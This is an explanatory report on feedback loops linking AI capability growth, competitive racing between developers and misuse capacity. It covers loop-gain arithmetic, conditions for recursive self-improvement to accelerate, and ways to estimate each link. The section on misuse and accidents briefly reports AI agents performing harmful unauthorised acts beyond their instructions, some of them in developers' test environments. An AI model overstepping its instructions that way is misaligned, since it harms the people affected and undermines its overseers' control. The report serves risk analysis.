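# Feedback among AI capability growth, competitive pressure and misuse risk, and how its strength can be estimated

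## The three quantities and the links between them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A more capable system helps engineers build its successor, earns money for more computer chips and gives competitors a reason to hurry. It also gives more people the ability to cause harm, and the resulting harm may lead governments or the companies themselves to slow development. Effects like these form feedback loops, in which a change in one quantity later causes a further change in that same quantity.

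Most of these loops pass through AI capability, competitive pressure or misuse capacity. None of the three has an agreed unit.

### AI capability

Capability is what an AI system can do, and researchers can only infer it from tests. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) name two common metrics and warn that both have flaws. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes successfully half the time.

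An ECI point means little on its own, but it can be related to computing power. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points (6.5 times the natural logarithm of 2). Task length is easier to picture, but it depends on which tasks are in the set, and results on software tasks need not carry over to other work. Both metrics are also affected by the evaluation gap, the term Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use in the *International AI Safety Report* for the fact that systems often do better in controlled tests than in real use.

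A single score also doesn't show which ability has improved, and different links depend on different abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capability, which helps to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" capability, which raises economic output. In their model, narrow capability can accelerate while broad capability does not. Similarly, skill in virology could matter a great deal for misuse but do almost nothing to speed up AI research.

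### Competitive pressure

Competitive pressure is the loss a developer expects from moving more slowly than its rivals. A company might lose customers and investors, and a state might lose military or economic standing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the result as a collective action problem, in which every company spends less on safety than it would prefer while their relative positions stay much the same.

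Definitions in the literature often combine competitive pressure with its effects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a structured way of collecting expert judgements) with 272 participants, defines "competitive dynamics" as racing that increases the risk of unsafe releases. That definition works for ranking risks, but estimating how much racing raises the risk requires measuring racing and risk separately.

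Because competitive pressure is an expectation, outsiders need proxies to measure it. One is whether a company brings a launch forward or cuts testing time after a rival's announcement. Another is the leader's margin, measured in ECI points or months. A third is the reasons companies sometimes give for their decisions, for instance when they change a safety policy. All of these can mislead. Better tools can also shorten testing, a narrow lead does not prove that managers fear losing it, and a company may blame its rivals because that is a convenient excuse.

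For states, Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose measuring a nation's total computing power in zettaFLOPS (10<sup>21</sup> operations per second) and counting its leading models in the newest generation, in the last three generations and in all generations. They call these measures notional. A gap between two nations on these measures would show which is ahead, but would not directly measure how much either government fears falling behind. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, a framework for risks that arise between AI and social institutions, expects measurement in this area to rely on qualitative judgement and proxies, which seems right for now.

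### Misuse capacity and unauthorised acts

Misuse capacity is the number of people able to do serious deliberate harm with AI help, and how much harm each could do. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens. They assume that the risk of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number, and so reason that AI assistants that made the group a hundred times larger would make the risk a hundred times larger.

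Proportionality is a strong assumption, because the people AI would add to the group may differ from the present 30,000 in how many want to cause harm and how many have a laboratory. Estimating risk from a headcount therefore requires, at least, estimates of intent and means as well, and AI may change neither.

Evidence about misuse capacity comes from uplift, access and known cases. Uplift is how much AI help increases a person's success at a task, and an experiment can estimate it by giving the same task to people with and without the AI. Access covers who can obtain a model, on what terms, and with which safeguards still in place. Known cases show what people have already done. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-made scams and fraud are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. On biological weapons, they report that several developers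 released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices. Such a result is a weak measurement because it doesn't estimate how many novices the models would help or how likely those novices would be to succeed.

An older case shows that an AI system's ability can fall far short of a capacity to do harm. In 2022, researchers changed an AI drug-design system so that it rewarded toxicity. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that it produced 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents within six hours, but someone would still have had to make one of them.

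Accidents involving AI do not belong in this count. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) distinguishes misuse, in which a person intends the harm, from accidents, in which nobody does. An unauthorised act by an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal with software tools and little supervision) is an accident when the agent does something harmful that no person asked for. Most of the prominent incidents of 2026 were of this kind.

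Combining misuse and accidents would make the estimates unreliable, because the two have different causes. Misuse capacity grows with the number of people who can reach a capable model. An accident, in which an agent exceeds its instructions, can happen in the developer's own test environment before any customer has access. That risk depends on the agent's capability, its tools and how well the developer contains it. Restricting public access would therefore reduce misuse but not accidents of this kind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar distinction and points out that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended. Some cases involve both, such as when a criminal deliberately misuses an agent and it then goes further than he planned.

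### What computing power does

Computing power, or compute, matters at three points, the most familiar of which is training. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Compute also runs the finished model, which engineers call inference. A developer can run its model for paying users, which brings in revenue, or for its own research staff, which speeds up development of the next model. A chip can do only one of these at a time. Research also requires experiments, which can use far more compute than the final training run. You (2025), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues found no public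 data on the inference compute that companies devote to research, which is a problem because AI systems use that compute to do research work.

Finally, the price and availability of compute decide who can train or run a model of a given quality. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write this as two conversions:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

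The price performance of hardware, $f_h$, determines how many operations an investment of $i$ dollars buys. Algorithmic efficiency, $f_a$, determines the model performance $p$ that those operations yield. As both functions improve over time, reaching a fixed level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed budget also buys better performance (the performance effect), so the largest investors move ahead while others reach their earlier level.

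Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first at a few large investors and spread later, which gives everyone else time to prepare defences. Open-weight models and distillation shorten that time. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anybody can download its trained parameters and avoid the cost of training. In distillation, a smaller developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues say this can spread advanced capabilities even from models whose parameters stay private.

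### The causal map

The table sets out the main links. A plus sign means that an increase in the first quantity increases the second, and a minus sign means that it reduces the second. The delays are rough inferences from how each link works, because the sources rarely give any, though Cunningham and colleagues say that the economic loops will be slower than the research loop.

| Link | Sign | Likely delay | Who describes it |
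| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability → speed of AI research | + | Short: staff can use a new model at once | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Speed of AI research → capability | + | Weeks to months, for new training runs | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Capability → revenue and investment | + | Months | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Revenue and investment → compute → capability | + | Long where it takes new data centres or power supply | Cunningham and colleagues; Clancy and Naugle |
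| A rival's capability → competitive pressure | + | Short: an announcement may be enough | Clancy and Naugle |
| Competitive pressure → development speed | + | Short for release dates, longer for investment | Kilian; *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Competitive pressure → safety effort | − | Short: a developer can cut tests before its next release | Kilian; *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Safety effort → incidents | − | Months, as flaws come to light in use | Kilian |
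| Capability → misuse capacity | + | Short for those who already have access | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Wider access → misuse capacity | + | Years through falling costs, days through open weights | Pilz and colleagues |
| Incidents → adoption of AI | − | Weeks to years | Bengio and colleagues |
| Incidents → competitive pressure | + | Months to years | Kilian |

A loop is reinforcing if its effects add to the original change and balancing if they counteract it. A loop with an even number of minus signs, including zero, is reinforcing, and one with an odd number is balancing. The research loop has no minus signs, so it is reinforcing. A race has none either, because one developer's progress raises the pressure on another, whose faster progress raises the pressure on the first. Kilian adds a coupling between companies and states, in which public money spent for national security reasons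 intensifies commercial rivalry, and commercial progress adds to governments' worries.

Delays can change how a loop behaves. In Clancy and Naugle's diagrams, growth in AI use makes chips, water or electricity scarce. The scarcity prompts investment, and the new capacity allows more growth. But if capacity does not catch up, scarcity suppresses demand. Power supply and chips take different lengths of time to add, so a nation with plenty of chips can still stall for lack of electricity to run them.

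The last two rows of the table describe opposite effects. Bengio and colleagues note that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption, which would cost developers revenue and slow them down, creating a balancing loop. Kilian describes the opposite response, in which intrusions into government networks have sped up the automation of cyber defence, and instability could push states to deploy untested systems sooner. In this case, harm increases rivalry. Both responses could follow one incident, and we cannot tell from the signs alone which would be stronger.

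### How published maps differ

Writers on AI risk mostly agree that competition matters, but they classify it differently. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues named four sources of catastrophic risk and the type of cause behind each: competition (environmental), malicious use (intentional), organisational failures (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They instead list the competitive pressure to put speed ahead of risk management among the institutional obstacles to managing risk.

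Racing does much of its damage by making accidents and misuse more likely, so adding up the risks from the four sources of Hendrycks and colleagues could count the same disaster twice. Adding up the three categories of Bengio and colleagues avoids this, but doesn't show how the total would change if rivalry grew.

Kilian comes closest to mapping circular causes. He divides structural risks into those that start from social structures, those that start from AI systems, and "deleterious feedback loops", and he draws a diagram with signed arrows. The diagram marks two loops, one about the information ecosystem and one about asymmetries of power, and both are reinforcing. A reader who took the diagram for the whole system would expect escalation with nothing to slow it.

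Clancy and Naugle's diagrams show competition between nations in more physical detail, including the cabinets that hold the chips. Nations in the diagrams also try to degrade each other's supplies, so rivalry can lower an opponent's capability as well as raise it. The diagrams exclude improvements in training efficiency, and the variables they describe do not include misuse by individuals. Cunningham and colleagues model the research and revenue loops in full, but their equations omit rivalry and misuse. None of these maps contains all the rows of the table.

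The arrows in these diagrams also don't show how large each effect is. Sienicki and Sienicki say that each arrow in a causal pathway needs its own empirical or theoretical argument. Cunningham and colleagues express the size of each effect separately as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a one-percent change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its gain. The strength of the link from capability to economic output, for example, depends on how output is defined. The revenue of AI companies has grown around threefold a year, but the effect on the output of the whole economy looks small so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

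## How the strength of a feedback loop is calculated

Suppose that a laboratory takes on 10% more researchers, changes nothing else, and completes about 4% more experiments. The elasticity of experiments with respect to researchers is then about 0.4. If it stays at 0.4 for large changes too, doubling the staff raises output by 32%, because 2<sup>0.4</sup> is 1.32. Cunningham and colleagues write the definition as

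$$\varepsilon_{Y,X} = \frac{\partial \log Y}{\partial \log X}$$

which is the slope of $Y$ against $X$ when both axes are logarithmic. The symbol $\partial$ means that every other input stays fixed. That condition is easy to write down and hard to meet outside an experiment.

### From one link to a loop

A feedback loop's gain is the product of the elasticities of its links. In the core loop of Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency ($A$) affects capability ($C$), which affects how much research adds to algorithmic efficiency each year ($\dot{A}$). Suppose 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and 1% more capability raises the yearly addition by 0.2%. Then 1% more efficiency raises the yearly addition by 0.4%, so the loop gain is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If either elasticity were zero, the gain would be zero.

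Multiplying the elasticities also partly solves the problem that capability has no agreed unit. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, and on that scale its elasticity with respect to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5. Using the square root of that measure instead would halve the first link to about 3.25 and double the second, so the product would not change. Both links must use the same scale, so an experimental estimate of how research output varies with METR's time horizon cannot be multiplied by an elasticity in ECI terms until one is converted into the other. Likewise, any index of competitive pressure would work if the same index is used to estimate both what raises the pressure and what the pressure causes.

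Algorithmic efficiency also affects its own growth without any help from AI, since past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find. This gives a second route from $A$ to $\dot{A}$, and the effects of parallel routes add:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\dot{A},A} = \varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

According to research by Bloom and colleagues (2020), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the first term is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. If it were 0.5 here, the total would be 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

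Cunningham and colleagues also write the condition as the core loop divided by one minus the direct effect: 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Both forms cross 1 at the same point, so they always give the same answer on whether growth accelerates. But 0.9 and 0.8 describe the same system, so anyone comparing two published "loop strengths" should check which form was used for each.

### Fading, steady and accelerating growth

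If algorithmic efficiency doubles while staff and computing power stay fixed, the yearly addition to efficiency is multiplied by $2^{\mathcal{E}}$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the total elasticity. The growth rate is the addition divided by the level, so it is multiplied by $2^{\mathcal{E}-1}$. If $\mathcal{E}$ is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. If $\mathcal{E}$ is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if it is above 1, the growth rate increases without any increase in outside inputs. The table gives the time each doubling takes if the first takes one year and the elasticity never changes.

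| Total elasticity | First doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | Fading |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | Steady |
| 1.5 | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | Accelerating |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 3.4 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time.

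Nothing physical can do that, so the elasticity has to fall at some point. One of their examples is a piece of low-level software that runs at 50% efficiency. AI might improve it very quickly, but only by a factor of two. Another is a pair of processes that both use computing power. If AI reduces the amount needed for only one of them, the other soon accounts for almost all of the total, and further progress on the first barely matters. In both cases, the growth spurt ends. A total elasticity above 1 therefore means that growth is accelerating now, but we can't infer from it how long the acceleration will last.

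The common term "recursive self-improvement" obscures these differences. A METR note (2026), which shares two authors with the same paper, points out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for fully autonomous growth. By the loosest of these definitions, recursive self-improvement began years ago. The total elasticity is a more specific quantity to debate.

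### Several quantities at once

Most parts of the system have more than one quantity that accumulates. A developer also builds up training compute, data, compute for experiments and compute for running models on research work, and each can affect how fast the others grow. Loops that share links are awkward to add up by hand.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for growth to accelerate by itself, which Cunningham and colleagues adopt. The elasticities go into a matrix with one row and one column for each accumulating quantity. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the percentage change in the yearly addition to quantity $i$ when quantity $j$ rises by 1%. The condition is met if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1.

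When a small change goes through the matrix repeatedly, each pass usually alters the mix of changes in the quantities, with one rising more and another less. For certain mixes, though, each pass multiplies every part by the same factor, called an eigenvalue. Over repeated passes, the mix with the largest eigenvalue outweighs the rest, so that eigenvalue determines whether the change grows or shrinks.

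Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two developers learn from each other. A 1% gain at either developer produces, in the next round, a further gain of 0.7% at the same developer and 0.4% at the other. If only the first developer starts with a 1% gain, the gains are 0.7% and 0.4% after one round, 0.65% and 0.56% after two, and 0.68% and 0.65% after three. The two gains become more equal, and their sum grows by 10% in every round. The dominant eigenvalue is 1.1, although each developer's own feedback is only 0.7. If a 1% gain at one developer produced a gain of 0.2% at the other instead of 0.4%, the eigenvalue would be 0.9 and the gains would die out.

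For any two quantities whose own feedbacks $a$ and $d$ are below 1, and whose effects on each other $b$ and $c$ are positive, the eigenvalue passes 1 exactly when

$$bc > (1-a)(1-d)$$

The product of the two effects in the loop has to exceed the product of the two shortfalls. In the example it does, because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies this reasoning to groups of AI developers. In one scenario, called global competition, no bloc has feedback above 1, but transfer between the leading blocs raises the eigenvalue for the whole network to about 1.15. Burtsev chose these numbers as illustrations, but the mathematics shows more generally that a measurement taken inside one company can miss a loop that runs through its rivals.

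### An invented example with all three quantities

The same method can combine capability, competitive pressure and misuse capacity. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured the real values. Each number is the percentage change in the row's quantity in the next round after a 1% rise in the column's quantity.

| Effect on ↓ of a 1% rise in → | Capability | Competitive pressure | Misuse capacity |
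| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Competitive pressure | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse capacity | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

The −0.1 stands for restraint. More misuse capacity leads governments, customers or developers to slow things down a little.

Now give capability a lasting push of 1%, for example through a permanent increase in research funding. With the self-loop alone, capability is 1% higher in the first round. In the second round the push is still there and the first round's gain has added 0.6%, which makes 1.6%. The third round brings 1.96%. The gains form the series

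$$1 + g + g^2 + g^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

where $g$ is the gain. At 0.6 the sum is 2.5, so the 1% push ends as 2.5%.

For all three quantities together, the end state is the point at which another round changes nothing. Writing $c$, $p$ and $m$ for the percentage changes in capability, pressure and misuse capacity gives

$$c = 1 + 0.6c + 0.2p - 0.1m, \qquad p = 0.5c, \qquad m = 0.8c + 0.3p$$

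The second and third equations give $m = 0.95c$. Substituting this into the first gives $c = 1 + 0.605c$, so $c = 2.53$.

| Effects included | Total gain through capability | Final change in capability | Final change in misuse capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-loop only | 0.6 | 2.5% | Left out |
| Self-loop and pressure | 0.7 | 3.33% | 3.17% |
| Self-loop, pressure and restraint | 0.605 | 2.53% | 2.41% |

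Pressure adds a loop of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Although this is much smaller than the self-loop of 0.6, it raises the final effect by a third, because it acts on gains that the self-loop has already enlarged. Restraint works through two loops, one from capability to misuse and back (0.8 × −0.1 = −0.08) and one that also passes through pressure (0.5 × 0.3 × −0.1 = −0.015). Together they cancel almost everything that pressure added. Restraint also lowers misuse capacity, but only by slowing capability, since the example has no direct arrow from restraint to misuse.

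The dominant eigenvalue of the full table is 0.59, slightly below the total gain of 0.605. The total gain determines the size of the lasting effect, while the eigenvalue is the fraction of a one-time disturbance that carries over from each round to the next once the mix has settled. The two numbers differ because some loops take one round to complete and others take two or three.

In this invented example, a gain above 1 would mean that a disturbance grows from round to round, whereas in the growth model of Cunningham and colleagues it means that the growth rate itself rises. Their elasticities relate the level of a quantity to the speed at which it increases, so capability in their model keeps growing even when the total is 0.5. The invented example describes only departures from the path the three quantities would otherwise have followed. A figure of 0.6 from one calculation therefore cannot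 be used in the other.

Burtsev's model connects the two meanings. He asks whether a small lead over an already growing path widens or shrinks. His reproduction number is the boost that better AI gives to research, divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Without delays, his equations imply that the lead widens if and only if progress speeds up as capability rises.

### Why feedback below 1 still matters

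A feedback loop with a gain $g$ between 0 and 1 does not run away, but it still amplifies a lasting push, such as a policy or an investment. The total effect is the direct effect multiplied by $1/(1-g)$, which is 2 at a gain of 0.5, 5 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.9.

Burtsev finds something similar in a simulated development path. In his weakest feedback scenario, the reproduction number stays below 1 throughout. Capability reaches a first threshold, halfway to the model's upper limit, after 21.4 years instead of 24, and a second, at 80% of the limit, after 74 years instead of 96. The dates follow from parameters he chose for illustration, but they show how weak feedback can change a distant date much more than a near one, because its effects have longer to accumulate.

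Climate scientists have long used the same arithmetic to relate feedbacks to warming. *Parameter estimation for computationally intensive nonlinear regression* (2009), a statistical paper on climate models, traces the relation to the Charney Report of 1979. The formula gives enormous numbers when the gain is close to 1, but *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity* (2010) shows that this extreme sensitivity comes from treating the feedback as linear and disappears in climate models with nonlinear feedbacks. For AI, too, the formula is most trustworthy for small changes and for gains well below 1. If it gave a multiplier of 50, the elasticities would probably change long before the full effect arrived.

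### What delays change

When all the effects in a loop are positive, a delay changes how fast the loop runs but leaves the threshold at 1, as Burtsev proves for his model. In that model, the delay is the time between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results, which he sets at half a year in his main scenarios. Extra staff or computing power speeds up progress but does not change the reproduction number in the simplest version of the model.

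The delay also limits how quickly an effect can grow. With a reproduction number $\mathcal{R}$ above 1 and a delay of $\tau$ years, a lead grows at a continuous rate of at most $\ln\mathcal{R}/\tau$ a year, however much effort goes into research. For $\mathcal{R} = 1.2$ and a delay of half a year, the lead grows by at most 44% a year. If the delay fell to three months, the maximum would be about 107%. Shortening the development cycle could therefore matter more than adding staff to a laboratory that already works very fast.

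Delayed restraint also changes the path. If restraint took ten rounds longer to arrive in the three-quantity example, capability would climb to about 3.25% above its old path by round 12, before restraint had any effect, and then fall back towards 2.53%. Someone who looked in round 12 would conclude that there was no balancing loop.

A strong balancing loop with a long delay can make a system unstable. Suppose a regulator removes 80% of any excess in each round. With current figures, an excess of 1 shrinks to 0.2 and then to 0.04. But if the figures are two rounds old, the regulator keeps correcting an excess that has already gone. The excess of 1 turns into a shortfall of 1.56, then an excess of 2.15, and the swings keep growing. When some effects are negative, stability therefore requires every eigenvalue to have an absolute value below 1, including the complex eigenvalues that describe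 longer swings. An eigenvalue of −1.2, for example, is less than 1, but it means that a disturbance changes direction in every round and gets 20% larger each time.

### How to estimate one link

These calculations require a numerical estimate for each link. METR identifies the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in the research loop, and describes the paper's own calibration as "very loose".

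The best evidence would come from an experiment in which a developer randomly gave some of its research teams a new model and others the previous one, then compared how much research each group completed. If the new model scored one ECI point higher and the teams using it completed 5% more research, the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability would be about 0.05 on the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use. Random assignment matters because otherwise the keenest or most able teams might adopt the new model first.

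Most available studies compare work with AI to work without it. They estimate the total benefit of having AI at one moment, but the strength of the loop depends on the benefit of making AI slightly better. Two trials on the same tasks, a year apart, could be combined to estimate the benefit of such an improvement. Even then, faster work on a task may not mean faster research, because a team that writes its code in half the time may wait longer for chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest randomising both the labour and the experimental compute that teams receive. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI labour in the experiment as a cheaper substitute for human labour.

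Nobody can run such an experiment on rivalry between companies, let alone on serious misuse. The next best option is a natural experiment, in which something outside the system directly changes only one quantity. Cunningham and colleagues mention that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Comparing the later progress of AI developers that lost capacity with that of the others would give an estimate of compute's effect on progress, provided that chance largely determined which developers lost it. The comparison would be misleading if the weakest developers had picked the worst sites.

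Changes in prices can serve the same purpose. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers' work can replace computing power. If compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers and a laboratory shifts much of its spending to compute, the two are good substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The sample has only four laboratories, and their relative prices probably differ little because they buy chips and hire staff in largely the same markets.

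Estimating elasticities from cost shares takes less data but requires a stronger assumption, that the laboratory divides its budget well. If another dollar spent on staff produced more research than another dollar spent on chips, a well-run laboratory would move money to staff until the difference disappeared. At that point, each input's elasticity equals its share of spending, assuming that doubling every input doubles research effort. A laboratory that spends 40% of its research budget on staff would then get about 4% more research effort from 10% more staff. But managers may misjudge or be unable to buy the chips they want. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the shares still show what a company believes about its inputs, which is useful but is evidence about opinion as much as about research.

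Another method is to ask people directly. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If a manager answers that twice the researchers would bring 30% more progress, the implied elasticity is ln 1.3 / ln 2, or about 0.38. The answer about doubling both shows whether a shortage of one input limits the gains from the other. Suppose the manager expects 20% more progress from doubling compute alone. If the two inputs worked independently, doubling both would bring 56% more (1.3 × 1.2). An answer of 90% would mean that each input adds far more when the other grows too. Such answers take little effort to collect, and they may be the only source of numbers for several links involving rivalry and misuse. But few managers have seen their staff double while their compute stayed fixed,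 so most would be guessing.

The remaining method compares trends. On a steady path, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency does not change, so the push from growing research effort ($R$) must exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. It follows that

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} = \frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}}$$

where $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. If efficiency doubled every 12 months and effort every 8, the ratio would be 0.67. Epoch AI describes how the conventional model uses such a comparison: if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs, the feedback would be strong enough to explode once AI did all of the research. The method is popular because growth rates are among the few things that outsiders can estimate. It also assumes that the growth in research effort caused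 the growth in efficiency, which is the hardest part to establish.

### When everything rises together

Almost every quantity in AI has risen quickly for years, and quantities that rise together look related even when they aren't. Cunningham and colleagues cite threefold yearly growth in AI companies' revenue and an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, both trends are straight lines over time. Plotting chips against revenue on logarithmic scales gives another straight line, with a slope of ln 3.3 / ln 3, or about 1.09. An analyst might read this slope as an elasticity and report that 1% more revenue leads to 1.09% more chips.

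The slope would be the same if more chips raised revenue by letting companies serve more customers. It would also be the same if optimistic investors paid for the chips while customers adopted AI for unrelated reasons. This last explanation is plausible because Cunningham and colleagues note that investors' expectations finance most of the laboratories' budgets. More years of the same steady growth wouldn't help distinguish between the explanations.

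*On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) describes how two independent random walks, series that move up or down by chance at each step, can appear to be related. Statisticians call this a spurious regression. The paper also cites a proof that adding a time trend to the regression can fail to solve the problem when the trends change direction or speed, as trends in AI have done.

Looking at departures from the trend helps, but a loop is still hard to measure because its effects run both ways. Suppose that within a single quarter 1% more capability raises competitive pressure by 0.5%, and 1% more pressure raises capability by 0.2%. If all the surprises in the data begin with capability, a chart of pressure against capability has a slope of 0.5, which correctly measures capability's effect on pressure. If they all begin with pressure, the slope is 5, because capability then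 moves only a fifth as much as pressure. If some begin with each, the same two links can produce any slope between 0.5 and 5, depending on the mix.

The order of events can be misleading about which caused which, because people act on what they expect. A company may build a data centre two years before the revenue that justifies it, and a developer may shorten its tests before a rival's launch because it has heard that the launch is coming. In both cases the response is recorded before the event that prompted it.

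Burtsev similarly concludes that rapid capability growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of strong feedback. For example, suppose research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. In one case, efficiency has no effect on its own growth, and the yearly addition to it is proportional to research effort. In another, the yearly addition depends equally on effort and past efficiency, with an elasticity of 0.5 for each. Both cases produce exactly the same history, and the ratio of the two growth rates is 1 in both, so we cannot distinguish them from the growth curve alone.

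Algorithmic efficiency would differ between the two worlds only if research effort stopped growing. After three years of constant effort, it would be 4.3 times its starting level in the first world and 7 times in the second. One month would be too short to tell the worlds apart, because the difference would be about 0.2%, much smaller than the error in any current estimate of efficiency.

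## How capability produces more capability, through research and through revenue

AI capability produces more capability through research and through the revenue and investment that pay for computing power. Cunningham and colleagues have made rough numerical estimates for the research route and written equations for the financial one. In autumn 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining how quickly research at Anthropic was progressing.

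### The research loop in numbers

To make the loop measurable, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, AI systems and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort ($R$). Growth in AI then accelerates by itself if

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} \cdot \varepsilon_{R,C} \cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The fraction is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. The paper estimates it from growth rates. Around 2024, algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, and so did staff and chips, which gives a return of ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

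The last factor, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, is about 6.5 on their ECI scale. They estimate it by comparing models' scores with the compute used to train them, assuming that better algorithms help in the same way as more compute. They consider it the best measured of the three factors.

That leaves the response of research effort to capability, which has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one more ECI point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

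The estimate of the actual response is 0.09. It starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code, and when studies had not shown that AI helped engineers. By Opus 4.8, the score had risen 16 points. Between those two releases, Anthropic surveyed its engineers for the system card (the technical document published with a model) of Claude Mythos Preview, and they reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087).

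Multiplying the three values gives a loop gain, g, of 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.585, and therefore a long-run amplification, $1/(1-g)$, of about 2.4. Both numbers are calculated here from the paper's values. A permanent 1% increase in research effort from outside the loop would eventually raise the level of algorithmic efficiency by about 2.4% instead of 1%. If past discoveries have no direct effect on the pace of new ones, half of that increase would arrive within about a year and a half.

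### How easily the verdict changes

Whether the gain is below 1 depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The threefold yearly figure behind the gain of 0.585 covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Ho (2026) of tenfold yearly progress across the whole process of making a model. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research becomes ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the gain rises to about 1.2. The necessary response per ECI point falls from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%.

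The reported productivity gain matters just as much. The table shows the gain for different combinations, with research effort tripling each year in all of them. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated the 2.5-fold figure for pretraining at the largest scale. The two lower productivity figures are the ends of the range in a METR survey of technical workers.

| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
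| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 times | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 times | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 times | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The fourfold figure is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the figure would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The paper describes this as very unlikely.

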